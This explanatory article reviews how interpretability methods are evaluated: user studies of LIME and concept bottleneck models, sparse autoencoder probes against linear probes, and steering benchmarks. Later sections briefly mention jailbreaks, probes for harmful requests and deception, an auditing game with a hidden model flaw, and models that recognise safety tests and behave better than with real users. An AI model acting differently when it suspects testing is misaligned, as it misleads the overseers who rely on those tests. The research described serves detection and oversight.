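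Pragmatists care less about uniqueness. If two circuits both let an engineer predict and control a model, either may be good enough, and Méloux and colleagues accept that this view is reasonable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to pragmatism but argues that claims of usefulness need a null test too. If an explanation improves a benchmark result, one drawn from a random network might improve it just as much.

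The scheme has limits that its proponents acknowledge. It isn't meant for exploratory work, which produces hypotheses instead of testing them, or for studies of what people understand. It also can't stop researchers from choosing questions that favour their preferred explanation. Someone promoting the formula 2·x1 could ask only about inputs with x1 ≥ |x2| and truthfully report a risk of 0. The remedy is for researchers to state which questions they asked, so that readers can think of trying an omitted input such as (1, 2).

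## Do these explanations help people and engineers do their work?

For a pragmatist, an explanation is good enough if people work better with it than without it. Researchers can test this without knowing whether the explanation is true. They need a task with a measurable result, such as the share of fraudulent emails people recognise, and a simpler aid for comparison, such as the model's answer alone. If people do just as well with only the answer, the explanation hasn't helped them with that task, even if it is faithful.

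### Huskies in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early user study for their 2016 paper on LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Afterwards the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

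| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. The flaw was also ideal for LIME, because snow fills a patch of the picture that LIME can highlight. The students judged only a bad classifier, so the study can't show whether explanations would also have made them distrust a good one.

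### Opinions and predictions

Many studies ask people what they think of an explanation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues collected 38 complete responses to a survey about how interpretable their concepts were. Each question showed the ten images that most strongly activated a concept, and some versions also highlighted the relevant parts. Such a survey measures whether a concept looks coherent, but looking coherent is weak evidence that the concept helps anyone. Annotators in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns even for random directions.

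*VisionLogic* (2025) describes a more demanding test. Participants first study images with explanations and the model's predictions, then see images alone and predict the model's output. A good score requires some knowledge of the model, but people can also gain that knowledge just from the images and predictions. A fair comparison therefore needs a control group that studies the same images and predictions without explanations.

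### Concepts as a second opinion

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) measured people's decisions in two experiments in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The model used six concepts in each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of support, including one that let them edit the concept values and see how the prediction changed. Each participant classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

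| Support | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. With birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group. They didn't differ significantly from the label-only group, so the result doesn't show that concepts are better than a label alone. The model alone would have scored 80% on these items, so a participant who copied every label would have done about as well as the label-only groups and 2 or 3 percentage points worse than the groups with concepts.

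Concepts could still be valuable if they helped people notice the model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, participants who saw concepts they couldn't edit were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). The bird experiment showed no such benefit. Judging by the published averages, when the model misclassified a bird, unaided participants were right roughly 70% of the time, those who saw only the label 55%, those who saw concepts they couldn't edit 50%, and those who could edit the concepts 60%. None of these differences was significant, and the experiment used only four misclassified photographs, so they may be due to chance. But they fit the worry that a list of reasons makes a wrong answer more convincing to people who can't judge it themselves.

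About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did. In the bird task, participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. In the email task, they changed 22% and 9%. They had some idea of where the model was wrong but left most of its errors in place, even with the birds, where the researchers had chosen photographs that showed every concept clearly. Ordinary users may therefore gain much less from editing than the simulated corrections by Koh and colleagues suggest.

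Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks can beat label-only support under certain conditions. For overall accuracy, that conclusion depends on leaving out the participants who never edited a concept. Those who did edit classified 86% of the birds correctly, significantly more than the 79% in the label-only group (p = 0.049). But leaving people out undoes the random assignment, because keen participants are probably both more likely to edit and more accurate. The researchers reply that leaving out non-editors made no difference in the email task, so keenness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This is reasonable, although keenness may matter more for comparing unfamiliar birds than for reading emails.

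### Agreement without better decisions

In an earlier experiment with much smaller groups, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues had 104 people play Blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model (*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, 2025). The model's concepts included the total value of the player's cards. The table compares players who saw only the recommended move with those who also saw the concepts.

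| Model | Recommendation only | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 84.6% correct | 91.0% correct |
| Less accurate | 78.1% correct | 81.4% correct |

The combined effect of the concepts was barely significant (p = 0.042), but the researchers tested for a difference in only one direction, had only 13 players per group, and made many other comparisons. The result would not remain significant after a correction for even two tests.

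Players who edited concept values agreed with the model's recommendation 87% of the time, compared with 77% for play without edits. Their moves were not significantly more accurate, which Furby and colleagues interpret as a sign of over-trust. But an edit could change the recommendation, and the researchers counted following either the old or the new one as agreement, which may explain part of the increase. Agreement with the original recommendation was 77% both with and without edits.

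The same paper also covers 12 dermatology clinicians who diagnosed skin conditions with a model that was right about 70% of the images. They agreed with the model's first diagnosis for 66% of the images on which they edited a concept and 82% of the others. Furby and colleagues suggest that editing helped clinicians trust the model to the right degree. But the clinicians may have edited concepts because they already doubted the diagnosis. No group of clinicians worked without concepts, so the study can't show whether concepts improved their diagnoses.

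People's edits usually made the concept values more accurate but mostly didn't improve the model's predictions, except those of the less accurate Blackjack model. One likely reason is that the model weights concepts differently than a person would. Questionnaires wouldn't have revealed any of this. Players who received recommendations from the accurate model without any explanation rated its "explanations" 0.74 out of 1 on average, the same as some groups that could see and edit concepts.

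Furby and colleagues also cite a more encouraging study, in which the accuracy of a text recommendation system rose by 20 to 47% when users edited the concepts behind its suggestions. Users can presumably judge what they want to read better than any model can, but few can identify sparrows better than a model.

### Detecting concepts with learned features

Engineers can also compare explanation tools with simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose a task on which sparse autoencoders plausibly had an advantage. They trained probes to detect properties of texts from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B, sometimes with very few examples, very unequal classes or some wrong labels. An ordinary probe uses thousands of activations and can easily fit accidental patterns in such data. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features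 learned by a sparse autoencoder should be less prone to this.

The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, an imaginary engineer tries five standard methods, picks the one that does best on validation data and applies it to new texts. They then added probes based on learned features to the engineer's options and measured whether the final result improved. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

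When data were plentiful, the engineer chose the new probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The new probes also brought no average improvement when data were scarce or classes were unequal in size. When some labels were wrong, the validation data were unreliable too, so the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe. The autoencoder probe did worse on average.

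The researchers also ran tests on texts that differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but this dropped to 0.64 when they translated the texts into French. The feature hardly responded to the French phrase. An engineer would not have learned this from an automatic description such as "mentions of living rooms".

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for sparse autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak comparison can produce one. Their autoencoder probes beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the activations at the last word fragment. The share rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while the standard probes still used only the last word fragment. It fell to 8.7% once the researchers added a standard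 probe that could also draw on the whole text.

Learned features did help the researchers find mistakes in their data. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature responded to many ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. In another dataset, a punctuation feature could distinguish ChatGPT's text from human text, because the ChatGPT samples more often ended in a full stop. An ordinary probe could reveal both problems, though the grammar feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. Features also have the practical advantage that websites already describe them.

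### Harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on a safety task, detecting when users ask a language model for help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Both sets included jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training, but the test set used different ones. The researchers expected features to work better than ordinary probes on the unfamiliar jailbreaks.

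The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test set. Probes that used several learned features were nearly perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders on conversations, which were closer to the task, reduced the gap but didn't close it. The autoencoders' reconstructions lacked some of the necessary information, since a probe trained on them scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the test set than one trained on the original activations.

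The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. While inspecting the autoencoder's features, the researchers noticed that the harmless training examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. They removed this difference before comparing the methods, so the ordinary probe benefited from a correction that the autoencoder had made possible. They still gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, mainly because several other groups had also found that simpler methods did better.

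### Steering

If a direction represents a concept, adding it to the activations should make the model express that concept. Researchers call this steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering and detection on the same 500 concepts in two Gemma models. For steering, a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

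3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that gets 2, 1 and 2 points on the three parts scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5 overall. If any part gets 0 points, the overall score is 0, so a model that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly scores 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
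| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering. Choosing features with labelled examples instead of by description raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests the descriptions were partly responsible for the low score, but it didn't improve steering. The detection test was also rather easy, since counting words, which doesn't involve the Gemma models, did nearly as well as the best methods.

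Of the methods in the table, the linear probe was among the best at detecting concepts and the worst at steering. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first of two activations is the strength of a concept plus a background value that varies from text to text, and the second is the background value alone. The best detector subtracts the second activation from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first activation, so its own direction is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would also lower the second activation and might disturb whatever the later layers use it for. The difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept is along (1, 0), as long as the average background is the same in both groups. This might partly explain why steering with that difference worked better than steering with the probe.

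Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* underestimates sparse autoencoders. They searched posts from eleven discussion forums for features that were active mainly in posts with a particular user-added tag, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. On several forums, these features steered about as well as the LoRA models in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting. An extra filter that selected features by their effect on the output made little difference, so features that matched a tag usually also caused the model to write about it.

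This is good evidence that autoencoders contain some features that steer well, but not that they contain one for every concept an engineer might need, because the method keeps only the best matches. The comparison with LoRA is also indirect, since the LoRA scores are for different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the forum tags, which suggests that these were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and recommend it for research rather than for products. They also think that training a model to follow instructions gives prompting an advantage that is hard to match.

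### Replies from autoencoder researchers

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the DeepMind results show about sparse autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes, because a classifier that uses a few understandable concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better than one that uses all the available information. The DeepMind researchers partly agreed, saying they were no longer sure that an ideal autoencoder should produce better probes. But they considered the size of the gap a bad sign, and they had based their decision on more than this experiment.

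Marks also pointed out that a linear probe used only to flag texts explains nothing. If such a probe outperforms an autoencoder, the result is evidence against the need for interpretability in that task, as well as against autoencoders. He sees more promise in cases where nobody has the data to train an ordinary probe. Suppose a classifier predicts professions from biographies and partly relies on gender. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor a man, the labels can't separate gender from profession. An engineer can still read the descriptions of the classifier's features and switch off those that concern gender.

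Marks and colleagues used this method successfully, but another researcher later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought but maintains that the method could help where no such shortcut exists. One commenter doubted that such cases would be common, since people willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could collect better data instead. Nobody in the exchange had an example that settled whether they are.

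### What developers do with activations

Smith and colleagues expect linear probes to be useful for monitoring, with little extra computation, whether advanced models behave unsafely. A probe uses activations that the model computes anyway and adds only one multiplication per activation. They also cite work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. In that work, ordinary probes again detected deception better than probes based on sparse autoencoders.

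Activations can also help developers judge whether a safety test is realistic. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers can try to suppress this recognition by steering and then see whether the model's behaviour changes. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited such work by Anthropic on its Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. He used it to explain why his team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on tasks with measurable results.

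Sparse autoencoders have a clearer role in exploration, when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. Anthropic researchers tried them in an auditing game, in which teams investigate a model that others have trained to have a hidden flaw. But Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning, which requires no access to activations, was a good alternative. These accounts come from the tools' developers and concern research trials. Evidence that a tool changed a decision about releasing a model would be stronger.

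### Useful without being correct, and the reverse

Smith and colleagues don't know why their probe for harmful requests worked so well. The language model may represent harmful intent as a single concept that the autoencoders missed, or the probe may combine many weaker signs, such as mentions of violence and phrases typical of jailbreaks. The probe's AUROC of 0.999 doesn't help determine which explanation is right. An engineer can use the probe to flag requests without knowing, but anyone who claims that the model itself distinguishes good intentions from bad ones needs to know.

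An explanation can also be correct without being useful. The concept values in a bottleneck determine its prediction, so participants in the email study saw accurate information about how the model reached its answers. But overall, they did no better than participants who saw only the labels. One possible reason is that many people already felt able to judge an email themselves, and the concepts, such as whether an email raises a problem, were partly a matter of opinion.

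Even a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can mislead. Suppose a model fails to detect a sparrow's striped chest and names the wrong species. The explanation correctly shows that the model found no stripes. Someone who looks at the photograph can spot the error, but someone who reads only the list of concepts sees a plausible reason for the wrong answer.
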